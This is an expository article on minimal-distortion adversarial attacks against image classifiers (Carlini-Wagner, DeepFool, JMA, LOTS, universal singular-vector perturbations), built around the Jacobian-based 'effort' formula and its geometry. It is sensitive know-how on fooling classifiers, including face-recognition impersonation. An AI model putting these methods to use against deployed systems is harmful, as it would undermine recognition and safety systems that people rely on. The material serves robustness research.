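# Minimal-distortion adversarial attacks that use the Jacobian to measure the effort of moving a network's internal code

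## What the attack does and the ideas it needs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output for it. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "speed limit 80". A change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can make such a network return a different label. In a minimal-distortion attack, the attacker chooses an output and looks for the smallest change to a given image that makes a given classifier produce it.

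The attacker also has full access to the classifier, including its architecture and parameters (a "white-box" attack). In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue that this assumption is realistic because someone who can only query a model can train a substitute for it, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the original.

### The smallest change that works

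Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out the phenomenon and wrote the problem down in the form that minimal-distortion attacks still use. Let x be the image, a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1. Let f(x) be the label that the network gives it, t the label that the attacker wants, and δ the perturbation, meaning the list of changes to the pixel values. The task is then to

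minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The condition f(x + δ) = t means that the perturbed image must produce the output the attacker wants. The other condition keeps every pixel value within its legal range, so that the result is still an image.

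Solving this exactly is hard because the label depends on the pixels in a highly non-linear way. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the strict demand for label t with a penalty. They minimised c‖δ‖ plus a loss that is small when the network favours t, and searched for a value of the constant c that gave a close image with the right label. This would give the exact answer for a convex loss, but neural networks are not convex, so it gives an approximation. They still found a very close adversarial image for every sample they tried. Their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show that the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Typical pixel changes of about 0.06 reduced one network's accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read but still left the classifier getting half of them right.

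Minimal-distortion attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, mostly because its length measures robustness; a slightly larger one would fool the network just as well. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an image as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label there. This is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a classifier robust at an image if the ball of allowed perturbations around the image does not reach the boundary.

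Measuring that distance for every image in a test set gives a curve showing the share of images that withstand the attack at each perturbation size. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting the whole curve because the curves of two models can cross. When they ranked defended models at different perturbation sizes, 17 of the models for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes) moved by at least five places.

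An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.5 proves that the smallest one is no longer than 0.5, but a shorter one, say of length 0.3, may still exist. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner note that the alternative, proving a lower bound, is sound but much harder in practice. Researchers therefore keep working on attacks that get closer to the true minimum.

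### Kinds of attack and ways of measuring size

The formulation above describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the output. An untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do, is easier. An attacker can build one from a targeted attack by running it towards every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. Some target classes are much harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

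*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, sorts attacks into two families by what they hold fixed. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a given outcome, as in the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed. A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum perturbation size ε and looks for the most damaging perturbation within that limit.

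The distinction between the families is not strict. To compare them, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack repeatedly, halving ε after a success and doubling it after a failure until the smallest workable budget lay between two values. They then narrowed that range by binary search. Some fixed-budget attacks did very well at finding small perturbations this way.

The size of a perturbation is commonly measured by its Euclidean length, the largest change to any single value (the maximum norm), or the number of pixels changed. Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the measure. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74 and a maximum norm of 0.03. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 on both measures. This second perturbation, a single conspicuous dot, is smaller by Euclidean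 length but much larger by the maximum norm. Neither measure matches human perception well, as Carlini and Wagner and *From Approximation to Emergence* both concede. Attacks that use the Jacobian to measure effort work with Euclidean length, largely because it keeps the mathematics tractable.

### Codes, logits and the Jacobian

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights set during training, and passes on a new list of numbers. The list a layer produces for an input is that input's code at that layer, often called its "latent code". For an image, the code usually has far fewer entries than the image has pixel values.

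It makes sense to treat the code as a single point in space rather than as a list of separate numbers. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the images that most strongly excited a single unit of a layer, and for those that most strongly excited a random mixture of units. Images that excited the same unit resembled one another about as much as images that excited the same mixture. They concluded that the information is in the space as a whole more than in its individual coordinates.

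The last code before the final activation function is called the logits. An ordinary classifier has one logit per class and predicts the class with the largest logit. The final function, usually the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. It preserves their ranking, but when the network is confident, a logit can change a lot while the corresponding probability hardly changes. Many attacks work on the logits for this reason.

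The codes that lead to the output the attacker wants form the target region, and an attack can be described as moving the code into that region. The attacker can change the code only by changing the image, so they need to know how the code responds to the pixels.

The Jacobian, J, is a table of derivatives with a row for each of the n code entries and a column for each of the m input values. Each cell measures how fast its row's code entry changes as its column's input value changes. For a ten-class classifier of 32-by-32 colour images, with the logits as the code, J has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. Multiplying J by a perturbation predicts how the code will move. The prediction is good only for small perturbations, because the derivatives change as the image does.

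(An older attack with a confusingly similar name, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack or JSMA, uses the same table for another purpose. It picks out the pixels with the most influence and changes those, so as to alter as few pixels as possible.)

### Four gradient-based attacks

Many attacks use less than the full Jacobian. They reduce the output to a single number, such as the loss, and compute its gradient, which is a table with one row that lists one sensitivity per pixel value. The fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack all work this way. DeepFool, however, computes a gradient for every class score at each step, which amounts to the whole Jacobian.

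*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. A targeted attack steps the other way, to lower the loss for the wanted class. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size w, this step shifts the output by εwn, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each pixel value stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to work on them. The method takes very little compute, but it doesn't try to find the smallest perturbation.

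Projected gradient descent repeats that step many times at a smaller size. After each step it projects the image back into the allowed set, so the total change never exceeds ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. Their conjecture is about how much damage an attack can do within a fixed limit, and nothing in the procedure favours a perturbation smaller than ε.

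The attack of Carlini and Wagner aims for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network choose a target class. Its Euclidean version minimises the squared length of δ plus c times a second term, which measures how far the target's logit is below the largest of the others and is zero once the target's logit reaches it. Szegedy and colleagues had instead applied the constant c to the size of the perturbation. A change of variables using the hyperbolic tangent automatically keeps the pixel values in range.

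The result then depends on c. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but those larger values gave larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, running a fresh optimisation for each value they try. In their tests of different loss terms, they used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 steps in each, or 200,000 steps for one image. They did this for completeness, and most runs had nearly converged after 1,000 steps, but the search over c still takes a lot of computation.

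DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is untargeted and much quicker. It treats the classifier as if it were linear around the current image, so that every decision boundary is flat, and moves the image to the nearest one. Real boundaries curve, so it usually has to repeat the calculation from the new point, and it finishes by lengthening the total perturbation by about 2 per cent to cross the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may miss the optimum. Still, on the image classifier GoogLeNet it found perturbations averaging 0.19 per cent of the length of the image vector, against 4.7 per cent for the older fast gradient sign method. Relying on the older method would therefore have overestimated that network's robustness by a factor of about 25.

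Some of these older attacks have held up better than others. When Cinà and colleagues allowed every attack 2,000 passes through the network, projected gradient descent was still among the five best on CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm, while DeepFool was among the weakest under the Euclidean norm. The seven minimum-norm solvers that Scionis and colleagues pooled in 2026 include neither DeepFool nor Carlini–Wagner. Beating DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner is now weaker evidence that an attack is near-optimal than it was in 2017.

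### The nearest point is not always the cheapest

DeepFool contains a basic form of the idea behind the Jacobian-based attacks. To find the nearest boundary, it divides each rival class's score gap by the gap's sensitivity to the pixels, rather than comparing the gaps alone. A rival that trails by 3 points, with a gap that closes at 10 points per unit of input change, is 0.3 units away. A rival that trails by only 1 point, with a gap that closes at 2 points per unit, is 0.5 units away, so the first rival is easier to reach despite its larger gap.

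The same thing happens when the attacker has to move a whole code. Suppose that a network has two logits, A and B, and that only two pixel values, p and q, affect them. Raising p by one unit raises both logits by 10. Raising q by one unit raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1. Raising both logits by 1 moves the code the same distance as raising A by 1 and lowering B by 1. But the first move requires changing p by only 0.1, while the second requires changing q by a full unit, ten times as much. Logits that respond to the same pixels in the same way take a smaller pixel change to move together than to move apart.

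Suppose next that the target region contains two points, one where both logits are 3 higher and one where A is 1 higher and B is 1 lower. In the code, the second point is a third as far away as the first. But reaching it takes a perturbation of length 1, while reaching the first takes a perturbation of length 0.3. An attacker who aimed for the nearest code in the target region would change the image more than three times as much as necessary.

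Distance in the output space does not measure effort, meaning how much the input must change to cover that distance. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024) base their attack on this point in *JMA*. JMA chooses its target point in the output space by the effort needed to reach it, as does the earlier backward-error attack of Beuzeville and colleagues, which came from numerical analysis.

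## Choosing the layer and describing the target region

To find the code in the target region that takes the least effort to reach, an attacker first has to describe the region in a form a solver can use. This is easy at the logits, because the common kinds of classifier decide by comparing weighted sums of the code's entries. The region is then the set of codes that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

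Let z be the code of the original image, a list of n numbers, and let the displacement d be the change in the code that the attacker aims for. The new code is z + d. Since the attacker knows z, every condition on the new code can be written as a condition on d.

### One-hot and code-word classifiers

One-hot classifiers are the ordinary kind, with one logit per class. For such a classifier to pick class t, the new logit of t must be at least as large as every other:

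zₜ + dₜ ≥ zᵢ + dᵢ for every other class i.

Rearranging gives dᵢ − dₜ ≤ zₜ − zᵢ. The right-hand side is the target's current lead over class i, which is negative if the target is behind.

Suppose that a network has three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1, and the attacker wants the third. The changes in the logits must satisfy d₁ − d₃ ≤ −4 and d₂ − d₃ ≤ −2. Raising the third logit by 4 satisfies both conditions. Lowering the first by 2 and raising the third by 2 also satisfies them, and brings all three logits to 3. This second displacement is the shortest that works, with a length of 2.8 compared with 4 for the first, but the Jacobian determines whether it also takes the least effort. The inequalities allow the tie, so the attacker has to push slightly further to make the third logit the largest.

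In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) use the same region to describe the backward-error attack of Beuzeville and colleagues. They write the region as (I − G)ŷ ≤ 0, where ŷ is the new output, I is the identity matrix, and G has ones in the target's column and zeros elsewhere. Row i is ŷᵢ − ŷₜ ≤ 0, the condition above in terms of the new output.

A code-word classifier gives each class k a string cₖ of n values, each +1 or −1. The network squashes its logits into the range from −1 to +1, usually with the hyperbolic tangent, then takes the dot product of the result with each string (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up). It predicts the class with the largest dot product, which is also the class whose string is closest to the output, because all the strings have the same Euclidean length.

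Leave the squashing aside for a moment, and let z be the list that the classifier compares with the strings. The target wins if

(z + d)·cₜ ≥ (z + d)·cᵢ for every other class i.

Moving the terms with d to one side gives

d·(cᵢ − cₜ) ≤ gₜᵢ, where gₜᵢ = z·cₜ − z·cᵢ.

gₜᵢ is the current gap between the target's match and class i's match. A one-hot classifier fits the same formula if cₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, because the dot product then equals logit k. Tondi and colleagues use this formula for both kinds of classifier. With l classes, there are l − 1 inequalities.

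The two kinds differ in how many logits each inequality involves. For a one-hot classifier, each inequality involves two logits, the target's and one rival's. For code words, it involves the logits at every position where the two strings differ. In the Hadamard codes that Tondi and colleagues used, any two strings differ in exactly half their positions, so with strings of 16 values each inequality involves eight logits. Researchers proposed code words partly as a defence, reasoning that a decision that depends on many logits at once would be harder for an attacker to change. This does hinder attacks that work on two logits at a time, such as the Carlini–Wagner attack, but code words only change the coefficients for an attack that handles all the inequalities together.

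Each inequality restricts the code to one side of a flat surface in the space of codes. Together, the inequalities define a convex region with flat faces. This shape makes it possible, once the network has been linearised, to compute exactly which point in the region takes the least effort to reach.

### Multi-label classifiers

A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of n labels, such as "car" or "person". The prediction is yes if the label's logit is positive. The attacker can write the desired predictions as a string cₜ, with +1 for yes and −1 for no.

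Every string of answers is possible, so there are 2ⁿ of them. The attacker could treat each one as a code word and use the formula above, but the list of inequalities would be enormous. VOC2012, a set of photographs with 20 labels, has 1,048,576 possible strings, and MS-COCO, with 80 labels, has about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

Tondi and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that each new logit has the right sign. For label j, the condition is

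dⱼcₜⱼ ≥ −zⱼcₜⱼ.

The n sign conditions are equivalent to the full list. If a rival string differs from the target's only in label j, then cᵢ − cₜ is zero everywhere except in position j, where it is −2cₜⱼ, and the general inequality reduces to the sign condition for label j. If a rival differs in several labels, its inequality is twice the sum of the sign conditions for those labels, so it holds whenever they do. In the solver that Tondi and colleagues use, the work per pass therefore grows with n instead of 2ⁿ.

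For example, suppose the logits for "car", "person" and "dog" are 2.5, −1 and −3, and the attacker wants the answers no, yes and no. The "car" logit must fall by at least 2.5, the "person" logit must rise by at least 1, and the "dog" logit must not rise by more than 3. Labels that the attacker wants to keep unchanged still need a condition, because the pixels that move one logit usually move others too.

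The shortcut works only if every combination of labels is allowed. In NUS-WIDE, another set of labelled photographs, "vehicle" and "car" are separate labels, and answering yes to "car" but no to "vehicle" makes no sense. If a classifier's decoding rule excluded such combinations, the permitted strings would behave like code words and the attacker would need the general inequalities again.

### Why the attacks use logits

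An attacker could also describe the target region using the final outputs, such as the softmax probabilities of a one-hot classifier. The region would still have flat faces, since the largest logit always gives the largest probability, but the Jacobian would be a problem.

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities is the softmax function's Jacobian multiplied by the Jacobian of the logits. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) proves that the softmax Jacobian can stretch a small change in the logits by a factor of at most 2(1 − p), where p is the largest probability. For a network that is 99.9 per cent confident, this factor is at most 0.002. Researchers call this flattening of the outputs saturation.

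Linear predictions of a class probability can be badly wrong when that probability is saturated. Suppose a two-class classifier's logits are 7 apart, which gives the leading class a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Closing the gap by 7 produces a tie, but at the starting point the leading probability falls by only about 0.0009 for each unit by which the gap closes. An attacker who extrapolated that rate to a probability of one half would conclude that the gap had to close by about 550.

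The probabilities must also add up to one, so whenever some rise, others fall by the same total. The rows of their Jacobian therefore add up to zero, which means that at least one row is a combination of the others and the Jacobian does not have full rank. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives the rank of the softmax function's Jacobian as one less than the number of classes, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. JMA's formula for effort requires a full-rank Jacobian. An attacker could avoid this problem by leaving out one of the probabilities, but saturation would remain.

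No such constraint applies to the logits, and their Jacobian usually has full rank. Tondi and colleagues found that it always did when the attack took few iterations. In longer runs it occasionally did not, and the attack then found no adversarial image.

Moving from the outputs to the logits does not change the target region's flat faces for one-hot or multi-label classifiers, because the final function preserves the ranking of the logits or their signs. It does change them for code-word classifiers, because the hyperbolic tangent compresses large logits much more than small ones, so the string that best matches the logits may not best match the squashed outputs. Suppose that the target's string and a rival's differ in four positions, with +1 for the target and −1 for the rival in each, and that the logits there are 4, −1, −1 and −1. These add up to 1, so the target's string matches the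 logits better. The squashed values are about 1.00, −0.76, −0.76 and −0.76, which add up to −1.29, so the rival's string matches the outputs better.

With code words, the attacker has to choose between an exact region with saturated outputs and an approximate region without them. Tondi and colleagues again chose the logits. JMA checks the classifier's actual decision after each step, so it never counts a mismatch between the approximate and exact regions as a success, but the mismatch can still lead it to choose the wrong target point.

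### Layers before the logits

Tondi and colleagues describe JMA as moving an image's representation in "latent space", and their notation covers the code at any layer. In all their experiments, however, the code is the logits. How well the method would work on other layers is unknown, and there are some mathematical reasons to doubt that it would work well.

The layer just before the logits is the easiest case. If the output layer is linear, the logits are Wh + b, where h is the code at that layer, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. A linear inequality on the logits is then also a linear inequality on h, so the target region still has flat faces.

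The attacker gains nothing by describing the target region in the last hidden layer, h, instead of the logits. The Jacobian of the logits is exactly W times the Jacobian of h, so after linearisation the same perturbations reach the target region in either layer, and the smallest one is the same. The hidden layer is also often much longer. In CaffeNet, an image classifier attacked in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016), it has 4,096 entries, against 1,000 logits. Many networks also set negative values in their hidden layers to zero. Each zeroed entry gives the Jacobian a row of zeros, so it no longer has full rank.

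Further back, the layers between the code and the logits are non-linear, so the target region has curved or kinked boundaries, may not be convex, and has no short description as a list of linear inequalities. The attacker could linearise the remaining layers as well, but would then be using the Jacobian of the logits again. Some early layers also have more entries than the image has values. CaffeNet's second convolutional layer has 186,624 entries and the input image has only 154,587 values, so small changes to the image cannot produce every displacement of that code.

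### Matching a fixed code

Sometimes the attacker cares about a hidden code for its own sake. For example, many face-recognition systems discard the network's output layer and compare the code of a new photograph with a stored one. In such cases, the attacker usually chooses a single target code and changes the image until its code is close to the target. This works at any layer and requires no description of the target region.

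Sabour and colleagues took the target code from a second image, which they called the guide. They minimised the Euclidean distance between the two codes while limiting each pixel's change to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In a test on 100 random pairs, using CaffeNet's last hidden layer, the network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 per cent of cases, although the optimisation did not use that label. On average, the distance to the guide's code fell to 12 per cent of its original value. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a faster version, later included in the CleverHans software library, in which the user sets the layer, the step size and the number of steps.

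They also tried replacing the network with its linear approximation at the original image, using the Jacobian of the hidden layer. This never brought the result closer to the guide than 80 per cent of the original distance, whereas full optimisation reached 50 per cent or less, even at an early convolutional layer. A single linearisation was evidently a poor approximation for such large movements of the code. JMA's task is easier because it only has to reach the edge of a region, and it can recompute the Jacobian along the way.

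The code-matching attack that Tondi and colleagues compare with JMA is LOTS, short for layerwise origin-target synthesis, which Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) introduced in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*. Let u be the target code and z(x) the code of the current image x. LOTS computes the gradient

ν = ∇ₓ ½‖u − z(x)‖²

and replaces x with x − ν / max|ν|. Dividing by the largest entry of the gradient means that the most affected pixel value changes by one unit out of 255 at each step, and the others by less. The attack stops when the code is close enough to u or when the classifier gives the wanted answer, and Rozsa and colleagues counted it as a failure after 500 steps. The method remains in use: *FAME* (2026) describes a version for face recognition with an adjustable step size.

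LOTS neither limits nor penalizes the size of the perturbation, but the form of its steps helps keep it small. The gradient ν equals −Jᵀ(u − z(x)), so each step is a combination of the rows of the Jacobian. If the network were linear and J had full rank, only one combination of the rows would produce the required displacement, and it would be the smallest perturbation that does so. In real networks, nonlinearity and the clipping and rounding of pixel values cause some departure from this minimum, but the choice of u is a more basic source of unnecessary distortion.

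Rozsa and colleagues used the average code of up to 50 photographs of the person they wanted to imitate. They tested 12 faces against more than 2,600 target identities. On the complete network, matching these average codes generally produced changes that were less visible than those from pushing the softmax outputs towards the target, with one exception among the 12 faces. Both methods failed for 41 to 45 identities, mostly the same ones whichever face they started from. They suspect that the network recognises those people poorly.

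In their comparison, Tondi and colleagues ran LOTS on the logits and averaged 20 images for multi-label targets and 50 for code-word targets, or all the available images if there were fewer. Such an average usually lies well inside the target region. In the earlier example with logits 5, 3 and 1, suppose that real images of the third class have average logits of 0, 1 and 8. Matching them takes a displacement of length 8.8, although 2.8 is enough for a tie. Stopping as soon as the label changes would avoid most of this displacement. However, the image would still cross the boundary wherever its path towards the average meets it, and the attack does not compare the effort of reaching different points on the boundary.

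Averaging can also produce an odd target. Tondi and colleagues point out that a crowded street and a football match can share the label "person" even though the network represents them very differently. They suggest this as a reason for LOTS's weaker results on multi-label classifiers. At the logits, the average of correctly classified images stays inside the target region because the region is convex, but at earlier layers it may fall outside.

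Sometimes no image has the target combination of labels, so there is nothing to average. VOC2012 contains 11,530 images, which would cover only about 1 per cent of the possible label combinations even if no two images had the same labels. For this reason, Tondi and colleagues had to leave LOTS out of their tests with randomly chosen label combinations.

Using real examples does have an advantage when the code feeds a decoder instead of a classifier. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, attacked networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. Their code-matching attack minimised the distance to a target code plus a weighted penalty on the change to the image, taking the target from one image or from the average of a class. They also trained a classifier on the codes and attacked that. On MNIST, this second attack fooled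 the classifier every time, but many of the resulting codes did not decode into the wanted digit. When the target was a zero, almost every image from the code-matching attack decoded as a zero. Kos and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier, which assigned high confidence to codes unlike anything in the training data. An attack that searches a region for the point requiring the least effort can fail in the same way if the region includes such codes.

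A classifier's decision rule describes the target region, so the attacker can keep the simplicity of code matching without fixing a target code in advance. Beerens and Higham present the backward-error attack this way, and JMA has the same structure. The attacker first linearises the network and uses a formula, exact for the linearised network, for the smallest perturbation that would reach any given target code. The attacker then searches the region for the code that needs the smallest perturbation.

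## Measuring effort with the Jacobian

A target region usually contains infinitely many codes, so the attacker needs a way to compare how hard they are to reach. For any displacement d, a short formula gives the length of the smallest perturbation that produces it, using only d and the Jacobian J at the current image.

### The smallest perturbation for a given displacement

Suppose for now that a perturbation δ moves the code by exactly Jδ. This is only approximately true, so the attacks often have to repeat the calculation. The attacker needs the shortest δ for which

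Jδ = d.

This is a system of n equations, one per code entry, in m unknowns, one per input value. With ten logits and 3,072 pixel values, n is 10 and m is 3,072, so if J has full rank, infinitely many perturbations satisfy the ten equations.

Any perturbation δ is the sum of a combination r of the rows of J and a vector s that is perpendicular to every row. Each entry of Js is the dot product of s with a row of J, so Js = 0, and s changes the image without moving the code. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖δ‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖s‖², so s only adds length, and the shortest solution has s = 0.

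The shortest solution is therefore Jᵀw, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J (its rows become columns) and w is a list of n weights, one per row. Substituting this into Jδ = d gives JJᵀw = d. When J has full rank, the n-by-n matrix JJᵀ has an inverse, so w = (JJᵀ)⁻¹d and

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

Multiplying δᵀ by δ gives the squared length. One JJᵀ cancels one of the inverses, which leaves

‖δ‖² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

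The effort is the square root of this number, so doubling a displacement doubles its effort.

Consider a network with two inputs, p and q, and a code with two entries. The first entry rises by 1 for each unit of p and does not depend on q. The second rises by 1 for each unit of p and by 1 for each unit of q. J then has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). JJᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The squared effort of a displacement (d₁, d₂) is therefore

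2d₁² − 2d₁d₂ + d₂².

For the displacement (2, 1) this is 8 − 4 + 1 = 5, so the effort is √5, or about 2.24. For (2, 2) it is 8 − 8 + 4 = 4, so the effort is only 2, although (2, 2) is the longer displacement (2.83 against 2.24). It takes less effort because raising p by 2 raises both entries by 2, which is all that (2, 2) requires. For (2, 1), the attacker must also lower q by 1 so that the second entry rises by only 1.

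Tondi and colleagues use the same formula, but their proof contains a mistake. They recast the problem as minimising ‖Jδ − d‖² and say that JᵀJ is positive definite, which would mean that δᵀJᵀJδ is positive for every nonzero δ. But δᵀJᵀJδ is the squared length of Jδ, so it is zero for any perturbation that does not move the code. Nonzero perturbations of this kind always exist when inputs outnumber code entries, as they assume. If the network in the example had a third input that affected neither entry, changing only that input would be such a perturbation. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, make the correct statement about a closely related matrix, whose rank cannot exceed the number of classes.

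The mistake does not affect the attack. ‖Jδ − d‖² has infinitely many minimisers instead of one, and the formula still gives the shortest. The argument from right angles requires an inverse only for JJᵀ, which is positive definite, and therefore invertible, whenever J has full rank. Beerens and Higham derive the same perturbation using the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix and equals Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ when J has full rank. Without full rank, some displacements cannot be achieved, and the pseudo-inverse gives the shortest perturbation that brings the code as close as possible to the requested point.

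### Cheap and expensive directions

The singular value decomposition of J shows which displacements are cheap. It gives n perpendicular directions in the code space, u₁ to uₙ, and n matching perpendicular directions in the input space, v₁ to vₙ. A perturbation of length 1 along vᵢ moves the code by σᵢ along uᵢ, where σᵢ is the i-th singular value. Moving the code by one unit along uᵢ therefore takes an effort of 1/σᵢ. Because the input directions are perpendicular, the squared costs add up:

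effort² = (d·u₁)²/σ₁² + … + (d·uₙ)²/σₙ².

When the code has two entries, the codes that the attacker can reach with perturbations of length 1 or less fill an ellipse around the current code, with half-axes of lengths σ₁ and σ₂. Codes on the edge need a perturbation of length 1, and codes on the edge of an ellipse with half-axes twice as long need length 2. If the attacker scales up the ellipse until it touches the target region, the point of contact is the code in that region that needs the smallest perturbation.

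In the example, the singular values are about 1.62 and 0.62. The long axis points along (0.53, 0.85), a direction in which both entries rise, and the short axis along (0.85, −0.53), in which one rises while the other falls. Moving one unit takes an effort of 0.62 along the long axis and 1.62 along the short axis. The displacement (2, 2) moves 2.75 units along the long axis and 0.65 along the short axis. The displacement (2, 1) moves less along the long axis, 1.90 units, but more along the short axis, 1.18 units, so it takes more effort overall.

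The ellipse can be very elongated in real networks. *JIVE* (2026), a paper on getting more varied pictures out of image generators, plots the singular values for two generators and finds that they fall rapidly. Random changes to the generators' input mostly did not alter the final picture, because most of each change lay along directions with small singular values.

Random changes are even weaker when a classifier has far more inputs than logits. On average, only 10/3,072 (about 0.3 per cent) of the squared length of a random perturbation to 3,072 pixel values lies in the ten-dimensional space spanned by J's rows. The rest does not change the logits, to first order. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues needed so much more random noise than adversarial noise to make a digit classifier misclassify images.

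When a singular value is close to zero, moving the code along its direction takes enormous effort. A value of exactly zero means that J does not have full rank.

### Why it is a Mahalanobis distance

In statistics, the Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data, taking account of the cloud's shape. If a point is displaced from the centre by d, its distance is √(dᵀC⁻¹d), where C is the covariance matrix of the data, which describes how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together. A displacement of a given length counts for less in directions where the data spread widely.

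The effort formula has this form, with JJᵀ in place of C. If we add random noise δ to the image, independent for each input value and with variance 1, the code moves by Jδ, and this movement has covariance matrix JJᵀ. The effort of a displacement is therefore its Mahalanobis distance from zero under such noise. Using a different variance for all the inputs would rescale every distance equally and leave their order unchanged.

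The attack involves no noise, but the comparison with noise gives another way to see which displacements take little effort. In the two-input example, the two code entries have variances 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1. When noise raises the first entry by 2, it raises the second by 2 on average, so (2, 2) is a more typical displacement than (2, 1). If the noise isGaussian, the probability density at d is proportional to exp(−effort²/2), so displacements that take an attacker less effort are also more likely under noise.

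Equal variances correspond to measuring the perturbation by Euclidean length, which weights all pixels equally. An attacker who wanted to change some pixels less could assign them smaller variances. If S is the diagonal matrix of these variances, JSJᵀ replaces JJᵀ in the formula. Beerens and Higham designed related attacks in which each pixel may change only in proportion to its original value. On images of handwritten digits, such an attack changes the ink but not the blank background.

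### Moving the code as far as possible

Other attacks fix the length of the perturbation and look for the one that moves the code farthest. The solution lies along the long axis of the ellipse. A perturbation of length 1 along v₁ moves the code by σ₁, the most any perturbation of that length can move it, and −v₁ moves it just as far in the opposite direction. These attacks are untargeted because the calculation involves no target region.

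Moving the code a long way does not necessarily change the label. In the earlier network, raising p by one unit raises two logits by 10 each, while raising q by one unit raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The singular values are 14.1 and 1.4, and the long axis is the direction in which both logits rise together. An attacker could move the code far along this axis without changing which logit is larger.

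Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, applied the idea to hidden layers, expecting a large disturbance there to grow in later layers and produce a wrong label. To find a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors on most images, they stacked the Jacobians of a hidden layer for 64 images into one matrix and looked for the perturbation that this matrix stretches most. They limited the perturbation by its maximum norm and measured the code's movement with a norm close to the maximum norm, so the solution was a generalised singular vector rather than an ordinary one.

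For an early layer of the image classifier VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoided storing it by using a power method, which starts from a guess and improves it by repeatedly multiplying it by the matrix and its transpose. Automatic differentiation can compute those products without writing out the matrix.

They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255 and tested the patterns on 50,000 images. They report that the label changed for more than 60 per cent of images, a share called the fooling rate. Among the layers they list, the best fooling rates were 60 per cent for VGG-19, 52 per cent for VGG-16 and 44 per cent for ResNet50. A pattern made from only 16 images fooled VGG-19 on 56 per cent of the test set.

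A larger singular value did not reliably come with a higher fooling rate. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value of 6,283 and a fooling rate of 50 per cent, while an earlier layer had values of 1,166 and 52 per cent. Distances in different layers have no common scale, and later layers can amplify or cancel a given movement.

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, restricted the pattern to 5 per cent of the pixels. Their version of the power method keeps only the largest entries after each multiplication and gradually reduces how many it keeps. A pattern built from 256 images fooled ResNet101 on 94.6 per cent of test images and a vision transformer on 52.5 per cent, but EfficientNet-B3 on only 15.2 per cent. The original dense attack fooled the same networks on 50.1, 26.0 and 13.5 per cent. Kuvshinova and colleagues let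 the sparse attack change a pixel by its full range but limited the dense attack to 10/255 of that range, so these figures do not show that sparse patterns are more efficient.

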